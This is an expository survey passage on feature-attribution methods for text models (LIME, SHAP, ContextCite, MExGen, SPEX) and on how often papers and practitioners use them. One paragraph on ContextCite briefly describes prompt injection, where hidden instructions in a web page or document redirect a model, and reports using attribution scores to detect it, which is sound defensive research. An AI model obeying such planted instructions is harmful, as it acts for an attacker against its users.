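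More copies take more time. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) using 5,000 copies in under three seconds on a laptop. A large language model is far slower. Fixing the random seed makes a result repeatable but no more accurate.

### Texts that nobody would write

Deleting words often produces text unlike anything in the model's training data. A typical LIME copy lacks about half of the original's words, so a 200-word review becomes a string of fragments. The model still returns a score, but that score may depend more on how the model handles broken text than on which words are missing. Sarpong and Commey list the use of such off-distribution inputs among the common failures of attribution methods.

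Even a single deletion can cause this problem. Deleting "not" from the sentence in the first example leaves "This movie is bad", which is ordinary English, but deleting "bad" leaves "This movie is not". The occlusion score for "bad" then depends on how the network scores an unfinished sentence.

LIME gives less weight to copies of the text with more words removed, while KernelSHAP gives a copy with only one word left as much weight as a copy with one word missing.

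Many tools replace the removed word instead of deleting it. A mask token works best with models like BERT, for the same reason as when it serves as a baseline. ReAGent, one of the methods compared in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), uses words that a second language model predicts. The resulting text reads more naturally, but the score no longer measures the effect of leaving the word out. If the second model completes "This movie is not" with "good", the score for "bad" compares "bad" with "good".

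### Long prompts and written answers

A prompt for a large language model can contain several retrieved articles, and the output is text instead of a class. Running such a model 5,000 times to explain one answer is rarely practical. Since 2024, researchers have adapted removal methods by scoring larger pieces of text, using fewer runs and turning the written answer into a number.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores the sentences in the context given to a model. The method removes random sets of sentences, computes the probability that the model would still write the same answer, and fits a sparse linear surrogate with Lasso. Users can also explain a single statement in the answer. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The method needs few runs because an answer usually depends on only a handful of sentences,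 and Lasso sets the scores of the rest to zero.

Unlike a chatbot's citations, which are supposed to support its statements, these scores measure how much each sentence the model read led it to write a statement. If the model misreads a sentence, that sentence should score highly even though it supports nothing in the answer. The scores also help detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the hidden instruction was the top-scoring sentence more than 95 percent of the time.

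ContextCite is equally likely to remove any set of sentences, so on average it removes half of the context. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite's surrogate as an approximation of leave-one-out scores. The approximation holds if the sentences contribute independently, as the two decisive ones in the Antarctica example nearly did. If two sentences have to be read together, the surrogate's scores can differ from leave-one-out scores as much as the first and last rows of the table above differ. *AttriBoT* speeds up leave-one-out, for instance by scoring large blocks of text before smaller ones, or by using a smaller model as a proxy. The smaller the proxy, the less its scores match those of the model being explained.

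ContextCite needs the probability of the answer, which many commercial services don't reveal. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) present MExGen, a framework that can work from text alone. It removes part of the prompt, has the model generate a new answer, and measures how similar that answer is to the original. They recommend using probabilities where they are available. Of the similarity measures they tried, BERTScore, which uses BERT to compare the two texts, gave the results closest to those from probabilities.

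To reduce the number of model runs, MExGen scores whole sentences first and then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. Its version of LIME uses about ten altered copies per unit of text and changes only a few units at a time, which keeps the copies closer to normal prose. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared it with PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the widely used SHAP library, which gives clusters of neighbouring tokens a shared score. They removed the top-scoring parts of the input and measured how much the output changed. MExGen's LIME did better on all five combinations of model and dataset, by 1 to 4 points. They also report that they found no paper describing PartitionSHAP and had to investigate how it works with text-only models.

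Automatic splitting can still separate words that belong together. The tool CafGa (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users group the words themselves, then runs KernelSHAP on the groups. In the paper's example, GPT-4o mini advises a customer who dislikes raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scores for whole sentences identified the two relevant sentences but didn't show whether the fact that tartare was the only dish had affected the advice. When the user made "signature and only dish" a separate group, it received a high score.

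Because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, CafGa requests ten answers to each altered prompt and counts how many meet a condition, such as containing "no". With ten answers, the estimated probability can easily be off by 0.15, which adds to the sampling error of KernelSHAP. The SHAP library allows up to 2,048 altered texts plus two for each group, so 20 groups could require 20,880 answers. CafGa therefore limits the number of answers to what the service can deliver while the user waits.

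### Scoring words together

Some recent methods drop the assumption that each word has a separate effect. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although each word is negative on its own. SPEX instead gives a score to the pair. In the two-word model, adding a score for the pair reproduces all four of the model's scores exactly: −1 for "not", −2 for "bad" and +4 for the pair.

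The obstacle is again the number of combinations. A text of 100 words contains about 79 million groups of up to five words. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few of these groups matter, and it chooses its deletions so that the pattern of scores identifies them. It can therefore handle inputs of about 1,000 words or sentences, whereas earlier methods for interactions could handle only about 20. On long inputs, it predicted the effects of new deletions up to 20 percent better than additive methods.

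It still needs about 20,000 runs for an input of 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this by a factor of about ten with *ProxySPEX*. They found that when a large group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too, a pattern that decision trees learn easily. ProxySPEX fits a set of trees to the model's scores and extracts the important groups from them. The additive fits in their comparison stopped improving after a certain number of runs, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. More runs reduce sampling error, but they can't correct the error from leaving out interaction terms.

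| Method | Approximate runs for 100 words or sentences |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 101 |
| LIME, default setting | 5,000 |
| KernelSHAP, default maximum in the SHAP library | 2,248 |
| MExGen's version of LIME, one level | 1,000 |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 |
| SPEX | 20,000 |
| ProxySPEX | 2,000 |

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, avoid these runs once training is complete. They collect prompts and answers from a model and train a surrogate to recognise which prompt sentences and answer sentences belong together. A second, smaller network then learns to pick out the prompt sentences that matter most for a chosen sentence in the answer. Explaining a new answer takes one pass through that smaller network and no calls to the original model. However, the method doesn't test whether removing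 parts of the new prompt changes the answer. It relies on patterns in earlier answers, so it could be wrong about a prompt that the model handled in an unusual way.

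## How often NLP papers use each kind of explanation

Several research groups have sorted NLP papers by the kind of explanation they contain, and feature attribution is the most common kind in most of these counts. Its share ranges from 9 to 58 percent because the groups collected different papers and defined "attribution" differently.

### Twelve formats in 218 papers

Shen and Huang collected 218 papers from 2015 to 2020 by searching the titles and abstracts of leading publications for words such as "explain" and "interpretation", then adding related papers that these cited. They included papers that aimed to explain or analyse an NLP model, task or dataset, to make one of these more explainable, or to give explanations in natural language. This broad definition covers studies of why a network classified a review as positive and studies of how much grammar a network has learned.

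Shen and Huang gave each paper a weight of 1, divided equally among the formats it used. Suppose there were only three papers. One highlights words, another highlights words and adds a written explanation, and the last highlights words, states a rule and shows a similar training example. Feature attribution would get 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83 out of 3, a share of 61 percent, even though all three papers use it. The percentages therefore show how research divides among the formats and understate how many papers use each one.

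Feature attribution was the most common, with 43.99 percent, so at least 96 of the 218 papers used it. Tuples and graphs, which lay out a model's reasoning as linked facts, had 10.15 percent, concepts 9.72 percent and rules 9.61 percent. Probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a network's internal numbers to find out what information they contain, had 7.79 percent. Free-text explanations in natural language had 7.09 percent. Training examples and maps of the network's internal representations had just under 4 percent each, and four rarer formats shared the last 4 percent. One of these, the "trigger", corresponds to a counterfactual explanation. It appeared in only three papers and had a share of 0.93 percent.

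Shen and Huang do not report testing whether a second coder would have assigned the same formats. Feature attribution leads by too much for a few disputed papers to change its rank. The order of tuples, concepts and rules is much less certain, because their shares are within about half a percentage point of each other, or roughly one paper.

### Do these formats answer users' questions?

Shen and Huang then compared the formats with the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank, a list of questions that users ask about AI systems. Liao, Gruen and Miller built the bank in *Questioning the AI* (2020). They first wrote questions that existing explanation methods could answer, then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about what their products' users wanted to know. Of the 170 user questions from the interviews, 124 fitted the categories they already had. They dropped 22 of the others that were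 specific to one product and grouped the remaining 24 into five new kinds of question. The version that Shen and Huang used has 43 questions.

Shen and Huang linked a format to a question if papers using that format had answered a similar question, then added up the shares of the linked formats for each question. For "Why is this instance given this prediction?", the linked formats were feature attribution, tuples and graphs, rules, free text and examples, with a combined share of 74.70 percent. For "Why is the instance predicted P instead of Q?", the only linked format was the trigger, with 0.93 percent. No format could properly answer any of another ten questions, most of which were about a system's limits or usefulness. Shen and Huang conclude that researchers have neglected the question of why a model did not give some other answer.

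Interviews by Liao and colleagues support this. Several designers who worked on text products said that highlighted keywords did not help users understand an unexpected output. Another designer had tried LIME on a model that predicted clothing sales. LIME could identify the boot cut as the reason the model predicted an item would not sell, but the designer wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

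Still, linking questions to whole formats is a crude way to measure what research can answer, because it gives some papers too much credit. "What would the system predict if this instance feature changes to...?" gets 46.10 percent, nearly all of it from feature attribution. Occlusion answers this question when the change is a deletion, but a picture of attention weights counts just as much without answering it.

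The method also gives too little credit, because explanations in the same format can answer different questions. When the model in the earlier example answers "by train", one could explain the difference between the scores for "by train" and "by car" instead of the score for "by train" alone. With integrated gradients, occlusion or Shapley values, this means subtracting one list of word scores from the other. The result looks like any other highlighted text, but it explains why the model chose one answer over the other. In the two-word model, where the sign of a single score decides between "positive" and "negative", ordinary signed scores already do this, because a word that pushes towards one label pushes equally away from the other.

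Rules and free text can also answer such questions. Liao and colleagues list rule extraction among the methods that can sometimes explain why a model did not make a certain prediction. Counting rules would raise the figure for "P instead of Q" from 0.93 to 10.54 percent, and counting free text as well would raise it to 17.63 percent. Both figures are still far below the 74.70 percent for the plain "why" question, so the gap is probably real, but its size depends heavily on how the explanations are coded.

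The number of questions in the bank also doesn't measure demand. Shen and Huang count 16 of the 43 as questions about what a system cannot do and why, including several about how an input would have to change to get a different result. Liao and colleagues had written most of those based on what existing algorithms could do, and the designers recalled only three what-if or how-to-change questions from users. The designers often ranked "why" and "why not" questions at the top. However, they were speaking on behalf of users, all worked for one company, and designed many products that had nothing to do with text.

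### What "44 percent" includes

Shen and Huang classified explanations by what a reader sees, so their 44 percent figure for feature attribution counts highlighted text whether the highlights come from gradients, deletions or attention weights. The share of this research that used methods such as LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients is therefore smaller.

Danilevsky and colleagues searched four major NLP conferences from 2013 to 2019 for papers with words such as "explainability" and "transparent" in their titles. They found 107 papers and kept the 50 that explained how a model arrives at its output. They recorded how each paper produced and displayed its explanations. At least two reviewers read each paper and chose its main technique, which was feature importance in 29 papers and surrogate models in 8.

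| Type of explanation | Feature importance | Surrogate model |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction, post-hoc | 5 | 4 |
| One prediction, self-explaining | 22 | 3 |
| Whole model | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 8 |

Only 9 of these 37 papers explained single predictions with a post-hoc method. Many of the 22 self-explaining papers used attention weights, though researchers dispute whether these weights explain a model's output. Some of the surrogate models did not score words. The three self-explaining ones presented their explanations as sentences, and the one that explained a whole model produced a taxonomy.

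If Shen and Huang's papers had the same mix, post-hoc methods would account for about 11 of the 44 percentage points. This rough estimate comes from a small sample and is probably too low, because Danilevsky and colleagues class some gradient-based papers as self-explaining instead of post-hoc. They do not say how many of the 22 papers this affects. Even so, the 44 percent measures how often researchers highlighted text, not how popular LIME or SHAP was.

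### The move towards explanations in words

A much larger count covers the years when large language models (LLMs) became common. For *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) retrieved 14,676 papers from the search engine Semantic Scholar and used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to classify them from their titles and abstracts. The model labeled 2,009 papers as relevant, 1,495 in NLP and computer science and 514 in other fields, such as medicine and psychology. It also assigned each paper one main type of explanation from a fixed list. Calderon and Reichart ran the model three times per paper and took the majority answer.

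One of them then coded 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model's choice of explanation type for 92. An error rate of about 8 percent is small compared with the main trends, but it makes the figures unreliable for rare types such as counterfactuals, which account for only 3.1 percent of the NLP papers. Abstracts can also leave out methods that appear later in a paper, and checking the coding against the same abstracts will not reveal these omissions.

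In NLP, feature attribution's share fell from about 45 percent in 2017 to about 30 percent in 2024, while the share of natural-language explanations rose from about 10 percent to about 25 percent. The shift is clearest in a comparison between papers that mention LLMs and papers that do not. The table gives combined percentages for 2023 and 2024, which cover the two years up to June 2024 because Calderon and Reichart count years from June to June. "Mechanistic" refers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a network do.

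| Type of explanation | NLP, no LLM | NLP, LLM | Other fields, no LLM | Other fields, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 37.4 | 19.4 | 41.9 | 24.3 |
| LIME or SHAP | 6.3 | 3.3 | 17.5 | 4.3 |
| Natural language | 10.9 | 30.8 | 6.2 | 48.7 |
| Mechanistic | 10.6 | 15.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Counterfactual | 3.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Among NLP papers that did not mention LLMs, attribution's share was still 37.4 percent, or 43.7 percent with LIME and SHAP, which are counted separately. That is not far from the 2017 level. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from the move to LLMs, which appeared in 2.5 percent of the NLP papers in 2022 and 66.7 percent in 2024. Although attribution's share fell, researchers were probably publishing more work on it than before, because the number of papers on explanation roughly doubled after LLMs arrived.

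Calderon and Reichart suggest two reasons for the change. Many older methods explain a single decision, which suits a classifier better than a model that writes whole paragraphs, and anyone can get an explanation in words by asking the model for one. They worry about the rapid adoption of explanations in words because researchers still doubt that such explanations are faithful.

Some of the rise may also be due to how they define the category. It includes chain-of-thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, and extractive rationales, which are passages that a system picks out of the input to justify its output. A rationale usually appears as highlighted text, so Shen and Huang's definition would count it as feature attribution. The 30 percent for 2024 is therefore not directly comparable with Shen and Huang's 44 percent. This doesn't explain the difference between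 the columns of the table, since they all use the same definitions.

LIME and SHAP are more common outside NLP. From 2015 to 2024 they were the main method in 4.3 percent of the NLP papers and 9.6 percent of the papers from other fields. Calderon and Reichart say this is because the software is well documented and people can use it without special training. Attribution methods as a whole, including LIME and SHAP, were the main method in 37 percent of the NLP papers and 48 percent of the others.

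They also reported two findings that bear on the objection that word scores offer only statistics. Only 2 percent of the papers explained an output through concepts, and only 5.2 percent of the NLP papers were classified as using a causal method (1.9 percent in other fields). The 5.2 percent shows how rarely researchers describe their methods as causal, because the language model judged whether the *abstract* described the method that way. It doesn't follow that the other 95 percent or so of explanations in NLP were statistical. A paper that measures how deleting words changes the output could easily be classified as non-causal, although deleting a word is an intervention on the input.

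### Counts for 2025 and 2026

The most recent figures for a general NLP conference come from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They selected papers whose abstracts contained words such as "interpretability", then had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. At the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), 108 of the 1,978 accepted papers dealt mainly with explaining models. Of these, 8.9 percent were primarily about feature attribution, 25.0 percent about concepts and 26.8 percent about mechanistic interpretability. A paper could count in more than one category.

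This figure is much lower than the 30 percent that Calderon and Reichart found a year earlier, but the two counts used different questions and are not directly comparable. A paper that applies integrated gradients to study bias may have attribution as its main method without being primarily about attribution. Moshkovitz and colleagues also checked the model's answers against their own for only 25 randomly chosen pairs of a paper and a question, of which 22 matched. Because there were 20 questions, this check gives very little evidence about the model's accuracy on any one of them.

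Comparing counts made in the same way is a better test of the trend. Moshkovitz and colleagues answered the same questions about 617 papers from three general machine-learning conferences, with two years of data for each conference. The table gives the percentages.

| Conference | Attribution, earlier year | Attribution, later year | Mechanistic, earlier year | Mechanistic, later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
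| NeurIPS, 2023 and 2024 | 18 | 11 | 18 | 23 |
| ICML, 2023 and 2024 | 24 | 25 | 8 | 17 |
| ICLR, 2024 and 2025 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 30 |

Mechanistic work grew at all three conferences, while attribution work fell at only one. These conferences cover images and tables as well as text, so their research may have changed less than NLP research did. But there is no sign in them of a general collapse in attribution research.

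In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) classified all 144 papers from the proceedings of a yearly workshop on trustworthy NLP. Explainability was a topic of 4 of the 8 papers in 2022, 2 of the 28 in 2023 and 13 of the 41 in 2026. They link the decline to a loss of interest in post-hoc methods and the recovery to mechanistic interpretability. Much of the new work uses sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. The counts are small and include no separate figure for attribution, but the growth in mechanistic work fits the trend at the larger conferences.

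### The counts side by side

The next table gives the overall percentages. From left to right, the columns come from Shen and Huang, Danilevsky and colleagues, Calderon and Reichart (NLP papers only, except for concepts), and Moshkovitz and colleagues.

| Kind of explanation | 218 papers, 2015–20 | 50 papers, 2013–19 | 1,495 papers, 2015–24 | 108 papers, ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 44.0 | 58 | 37.2 | 8.9 |
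| Rules | 9.6 | 14 | no category | no question |
| Concepts | 9.7 | no category | 2 | 25.0 |
| Natural language | 7.1 | up to 12 | 14.8 | no question |
| Counterfactuals | 0.9 | no category | 3.1 | no question |
| Training examples | 3.9 | 6 | no category | 3.6 |
| Probing and mechanistic | 7.8 | excluded | 22.4 | 26.8 (mechanistic only) |

The figures in the top row differ partly because the collections covered different kinds of studies. Danilevsky and colleagues left out studies of what a network has learned in general, which makes every other share larger. Removing probing and maps of internal representations from Shen and Huang's collection would raise their figure for feature attribution from 44 to 50 percent, closer to the 58 percent in the next column. The 58 percent also excludes surrogates such as LIME, which have their own category in that column, while the 37.2 percent includes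 them.

The figures in the row for concepts measure different things, so the drop from 10 to 2 percent and the rise to 25 percent don't show a trend. Shen and Huang included papers that translate a network's internal representations into terms people understand, such as a dictionary definition of a word's sense. Calderon and Reichart counted papers that explain how a concept in the input, such as its tone, affects the output. Moshkovitz and colleagues explicitly included sparse autoencoders, which are used to find concepts inside the network and need not explain any particular output. Lyu and colleagues point out that some researchers even use "concept" for a phrase in the text. Under that definition, a highlighted phrase would be a concept explanation.

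Rules are also hard to compare. The 14 percent from Danilevsky and colleagues includes decision trees and small programs that a model writes to solve a problem. Shen and Huang counted rules and grammars, but put trees and graphs in a separate format. Calderon and Reichart had no category for rules, so a paper that extracted if-then rules from a network had to be counted in another category. The table therefore can't show whether rule explanations have become more or less common.

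Lyu and colleagues trace much of this confusion to lists that mix different properties of an explanation. Some lists, for example, treat "local", "global" and "example-based" as separate categories, although an explanation can be both local and example-based. The table also mixes properties. "Natural language" refers to the form of an explanation, "concepts" to the units it uses, and "mechanistic" to the part of the model it describes. A sentence that tells a user which concept a neuron responds to would fit all three.

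### Law and medicine

Within a single field, the choice of explanation depends on the kind of text and on who has to act on the result. In *Explainable NLLP*, Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues sorted about 40 papers on legal text into the categories used by Danilevsky and colleagues. Feature importance was again the largest category, with 22 papers. The second largest, with 11, uses the model's intermediate steps as the explanation. For example, a model might first predict which legally relevant facts are present, then use those facts to predict the outcome of the case. A lawyer can check each step, which a list of scored words doesn't allow.

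In 17 of the legal papers (over 40 percent), researchers scored features or fitted a surrogate after the prediction, compared with 9 of the 50 general NLP papers (18 percent). However, the search for legal papers had no date limits and covered law journals and unpublished manuscripts as well as conferences. Some of the surrogates also differed from LIME in that they picked out relevant passages without using the main model's prediction, so it is doubtful whether they explained that prediction at all.

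In *From Explainable to Interpretable Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing in Healthcare* (2024), a review of medical NLP, attention was the most common method, with 11 uses, compared with 8 for feature importance and 3 each for LIME and SHAP. Feature attribution was more common than attention in *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline*, where 11 studies used feature attribution, 7 of them SHAP, and 3 used attention. Many of those studies explained conventional classifiers such as random forests, which have no attention weights. These classifiers often take measurements as input, such as the length of pauses, so the attribution scores may not have been for words.

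Neuroscience is a clear exception. Of the neuroscience papers that Calderon and Reichart found, 64 percent use probing, because researchers want to compare a model's internal representations with brain activity. Knowing which word contributed most to one output is not very useful for that comparison.

### Papers and practice

These figures describe what researchers publish, which can differ greatly from what people use. LIME and SHAP were the main method in only 4.3 percent of the NLP papers that Calderon and Reichart examined, but the 15 experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) mentioned them most. A company that runs SHAP on its hate-speech filter may never publish a paper about it. Researchers also have reason to write about new methods whether or not anyone adopts them. About two thirds of the ACL 2025 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined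 proposed a new method as their main contribution.

The counts also include both papers that support a method and papers that criticize it. Calderon and Reichart's scheme puts a paper arguing that attention weights are misleading under feature attribution, so a dispute about a method can make it look more popular. The attribution papers in their NLP collection had an average of 20.6 citations, compared with 13.2 for natural-language explanations and 27.3 for mechanistic work. These averages are no better as a measure of approval, because people also cite papers to disagree with them, and older papers have had longer to collect citations.

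## What practitioners say they use

In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, researchers at the Technical University of Munich interviewed 15 people who build text models about how their companies explain those models. They believe it is the first study of its kind. Of the 94 experts they contacted, 14 agreed to talk, and a referral brought one more. The interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024.

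The study included only people with experience in both NLP and explainability, so it can show which methods such people choose and what they think of them, but not how many NLP teams explain their models.

### Fifteen interviews about text

Eight of the interviewees named SHAP, seven named LIME, and six named gradient methods such as integrated gradients. Three also mentioned other methods, which were attention-based scores, explainable word embeddings, and decision trees. The paper lists no concept, counterfactual, or natural-language explanations among the methods the interviewees used.

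Most of the interviewees' tasks were classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, misinformation and signs of depression, matching CVs to jobs, and deciding whether to accept insurance claims. LIME and SHAP suit such tasks well. Two interviewees wanted to debug models for tasks such as machine translation, where it is harder to choose which number to explain.

The paper also reports that all 15 used "perturbation-based" methods, the family that includes SHAP and LIME. This figure may be too high, because it equals the eight mentions of SHAP plus the seven of LIME, and that sum counts twice anyone who named both. If three people had named both, only 12 people would have used either. If everyone used at least one, as the text states, then the numbers imply that nobody used both, which would be surprising among specialists, some of whom added further methods to compare explanations.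 From the counts alone, the number of people who used SHAP or LIME could be anything from 8 to 15.

A second, less important inconsistency concerns where the participants worked. The paper lists ten people from industry and five from universities, but its discussion of limitations gives nine and six. One of the ten worked in a start-up's research and development lab, so the researchers may have classified that person differently the second time.

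### Goals and complaints

The researchers classed 13 of the 15 interviewees as wanting explanations at least partly to justify a model's outputs, usually to win the trust of users or clients or to comply with regulations. Some described doctors and patients who were afraid to rely on a system that came without explanations. Four wanted explanations to help debug the model. Explainability was a main requirement in the work of seven interviewees, including those in finance and medicine, an optional extra for five, and neither for the other three.

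Eleven of the 15 (73 percent) said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. This is good evidence that dissatisfaction is common among people who know the methods well, but it is not a reliable estimate for the profession. The respondents were volunteers, and even a random sample of this size would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 48 to 89 percent.

A common complaint was that nobody knew how to tell whether an explanation was good. Interviewees had no agreed measure of quality and no benchmark for comparing methods. They also rarely had human-written explanations to check against, because these are expensive to collect. The complaints came mainly from the industry interviewees, and the researchers don't report how many people raised each one.

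Other complaints were more practical. Explanations took so much memory and computing time that they could arrive too late for systems that had to respond immediately. Some software libraries were no longer maintained, and existing tools covered only a fixed set of classification tasks. The interviewees considered their usual methods infeasible for large language models, though newer methods such as ContextCite and MExGen have reduced that problem.

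Attribution scores would be hard to interpret even if they took less computation. Interviewees said that explanations they understood themselves were often unclear to clients and project partners. One engineer also struggled to interpret the explanations of a model for medical texts. An engineer who knows what a score means can't judge whether the word *should* matter, and a doctor who can judge that might misread the score.

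### A more favourable questionnaire

Besides counting papers, Moshkovitz and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask about recent projects, not limited to those involving text. Of the 34 respondents who had used post-hoc explanations, 24 were academics and only six worked in industry. The table shows the kinds of explanation they reported. Respondents could choose several.

| Kind of explanation | Respondents | Percent |
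|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 24 | 70.6 |
| Concepts | 10 | 29.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 9 | 26.5 |
| Inherently interpretable model | 9 | 26.5 |
| Based on a large language model | 8 | 23.5 |
| Mechanistic | 4 | 11.8 |
| Training examples | 3 | 8.8 |

Feature attribution has a clear lead, but the question covered methods that people had used *or studied*, so the results would also include an academic who wrote a paper criticising SHAP. There was no separate category for rules.

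SHAP and LIME dominated much less here than in the Munich interviews. The respondents mentioned attribution techniques 24 times, naming 16 different ones. Each of the other 14 techniques came up at least once, so SHAP and LIME together account for at most 10 of the 24 mentions.

The questionnaire also asked respondents why they chose their method. Eighteen of the 34 said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and 10 said rigorous research supported it. Another nine respondents used only models that are interpretable by design, and six of them cited rigorous research as a reason. These groups are small, but the difference suggests that people who add explanations afterwards often choose a method because it is readily available.

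Eight of the 34 practitioners never evaluated whether their explanations were correct. Five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations, which shows that an explanation is plausible but not that it is faithful to the model. The two most common complaints were not knowing how to check an explanation's quality, with 15 mentions, and difficulty explaining the results to end users.

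Yet 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, while only 4 of the 15 NLP interviewees found theirs sufficient. Both results can hold because a method can help with a project and still fall short of its goal. The goals also differed. Twenty respondents wanted to understand patterns in their data, 18 wanted to debug models, and only three mentioned compliance with regulations. A rough indication of what a model relies on can be useful for the first two goals. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

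### How recruitment changes the answer

Four other studies asked about machine learning in general. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) reports interviews with practitioners in healthcare and policy. The interviews in *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) covered many aspects of quality besides explanation. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed people mostly at German companies. The largest survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. The next table lists these studies with the Munich interviews.

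| Study | Who answered | Chosen for experience with explanations? | About text? | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* | 15 experts | yes | yes | SHAP 8, LIME 7 |
| *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* | 26 practitioners | yes | no | all used methods such as LIME and SHAP, 12 also gradient methods |
| *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* | 42 practitioners | no | no | one used explanations in production |
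| Habiba and colleagues | 14 practitioners | no | 3 of 14 listed NLP as a speciality | SHAP and LIME frequent |
| Bank of England | 118 firms | no | no | SHAP at 64 percent |

Much of the contrast between 26 out of 26 and 1 out of 42 comes from recruitment. The first group consisted of people who regularly used explanations, so the result is weak evidence about anyone else. The studies also counted different things. Several of the 42 had evidently tried explanation tools, because they complained that the explanations didn't always make sense and seemed to get worse as models grew or used more features. One preferred an interpretable model for an application under regulatory constraints. But only one of the 42 reported relying on explanation techniques to make a finished product more trustworthy.

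Habiba and colleagues found a similar division between what developers use themselves and what they give to others. Their interviewees used SHAP and LIME to understand how models work, but typically turned to tailored approaches when stakeholders had specific requirements. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of interviews and other empirical studies, draws on this work and reports that practitioners increasingly customise SHAP and LIME to show the features that matter most to their stakeholders. If so, a count of SHAP users leaves out a good deal of the variation in the explanations people see.

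The Bank of England survey is the strongest evidence that SHAP is common in business, though it covers only one industry. Of the firms that used AI, 81 percent used some explanation method. The most popular was feature importance, at 72 percent, followed by SHAP. The bank describes feature importance as a general ranking of a model's inputs, so this method does not explain individual predictions.

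Few of these SHAP scores can have been for words. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and is usually used on tables of data, accounted for 32 percent of the firms' AI applications, and transformers for only 10 percent. The survey doesn't match methods to models, so it doesn't show how many firms ran SHAP on text. These figures are also from 2024, when adoption was 75 percent. The next edition of the survey, published in October 2026, put adoption at 86 percent (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*), and the mix of models may have changed too.

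### Documented tools for text

Documents from the organisations that build explanation tools are better evidence of deployment than interviews, but few cover text models. *The Explabox* (2024) describes a toolkit that the Netherlands National Police developed and used to analyse text classifiers. It offers LIME and KernelSHAP alongside anchors, other local rules and counterfactuals, so at least one organisation has made several competing formats available in one place. It also includes ready-made configurations for new users, such as LIME with its default settings. Many users will probably keep these defaults, including the kernel width, which can change the sign of a word's score. The paper doesn't report which kinds of explanation police staff choose most, or whether an explanation has ever led them to change a model.

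*More Questions than Answers?* (2024) describes a web application that uses SHAP and LIME to support decisions about source code. A classifier predicts whether Python files implement machine learning, and the application highlights the words that count for or against the prediction. The developers had hoped that the highlights would help users, but users struggled to understand them. The attempt failed at the point where Habiba's interviewees turned to tailored explanations.

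Regulation could bring more word scores into products without making them more useful. The EU AI Act requires that users of high-risk systems can interpret the outputs, but it does not specify a method. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight legal, compliance and technical experts in Europe about this requirement, after contacting 50. One called tools like SHAP too technical for most end users. Several feared that companies would adopt superficial explanations just to satisfy the law. These are a few experts' predictions, but they show why a SHAP chart in a compliance file would be weak evidence that anyone understood the model.

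### Why SHAP and LIME are rarer in NLP papers

Part of the gap between the Munich interviews and Calderon and Reichart's figure of about 4 percent for LIME and SHAP comes from how uses were counted. Their figure covers only each paper's main type of explanation, so a paper that tested a new method against LIME and SHAP would count only towards the new one. An interviewee who had used SHAP on a single project could still name it. Developers also don't need a new method, and can use ten-year-old software to find out why a filter rejected a message.

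The two methods are also convenient because, unlike gradient methods, they work on a supplier's model even without access to its internals. This matters in finance, where outside suppliers provided a third of the AI applications in the 2024 survey. The questionnaire by Moshkovitz and colleagues supports convenience as a motive, though most of its respondents were academics. There is less evidence for text, because the Munich paper doesn't report why its interviewees chose SHAP or LIME.

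Researchers and practitioners were working on different models. Most of the recent papers in Calderon and Reichart's NLP collection mentioned large language models, while most of the Munich interviewees described classification tasks. The Munich researchers suggest that smaller models are often good enough for such tasks and easier to explain. They expect practitioners who adopt large language models to rely less on SHAP and LIME and more on methods designed for those models.

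## What has been proved about attribution methods

In the Munich interviews, practitioners complained that nobody knew how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Tests can help, but a bad result may be due to the altered inputs, the model or the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of a test that would separate these causes, so they turned to axioms, which are properties that every list of scores should have. Once researchers state an axiom precisely, they can prove which methods always satisfy it.

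### The axioms

Let F(x) be the model's score for a text x, let x′ be the baseline, and let $\phi_i(F)$ be the score a method gives word i.

| Axiom | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the difference from the baseline. | $\sum_i \phi_i(F) = F(x) - F(x')$ |
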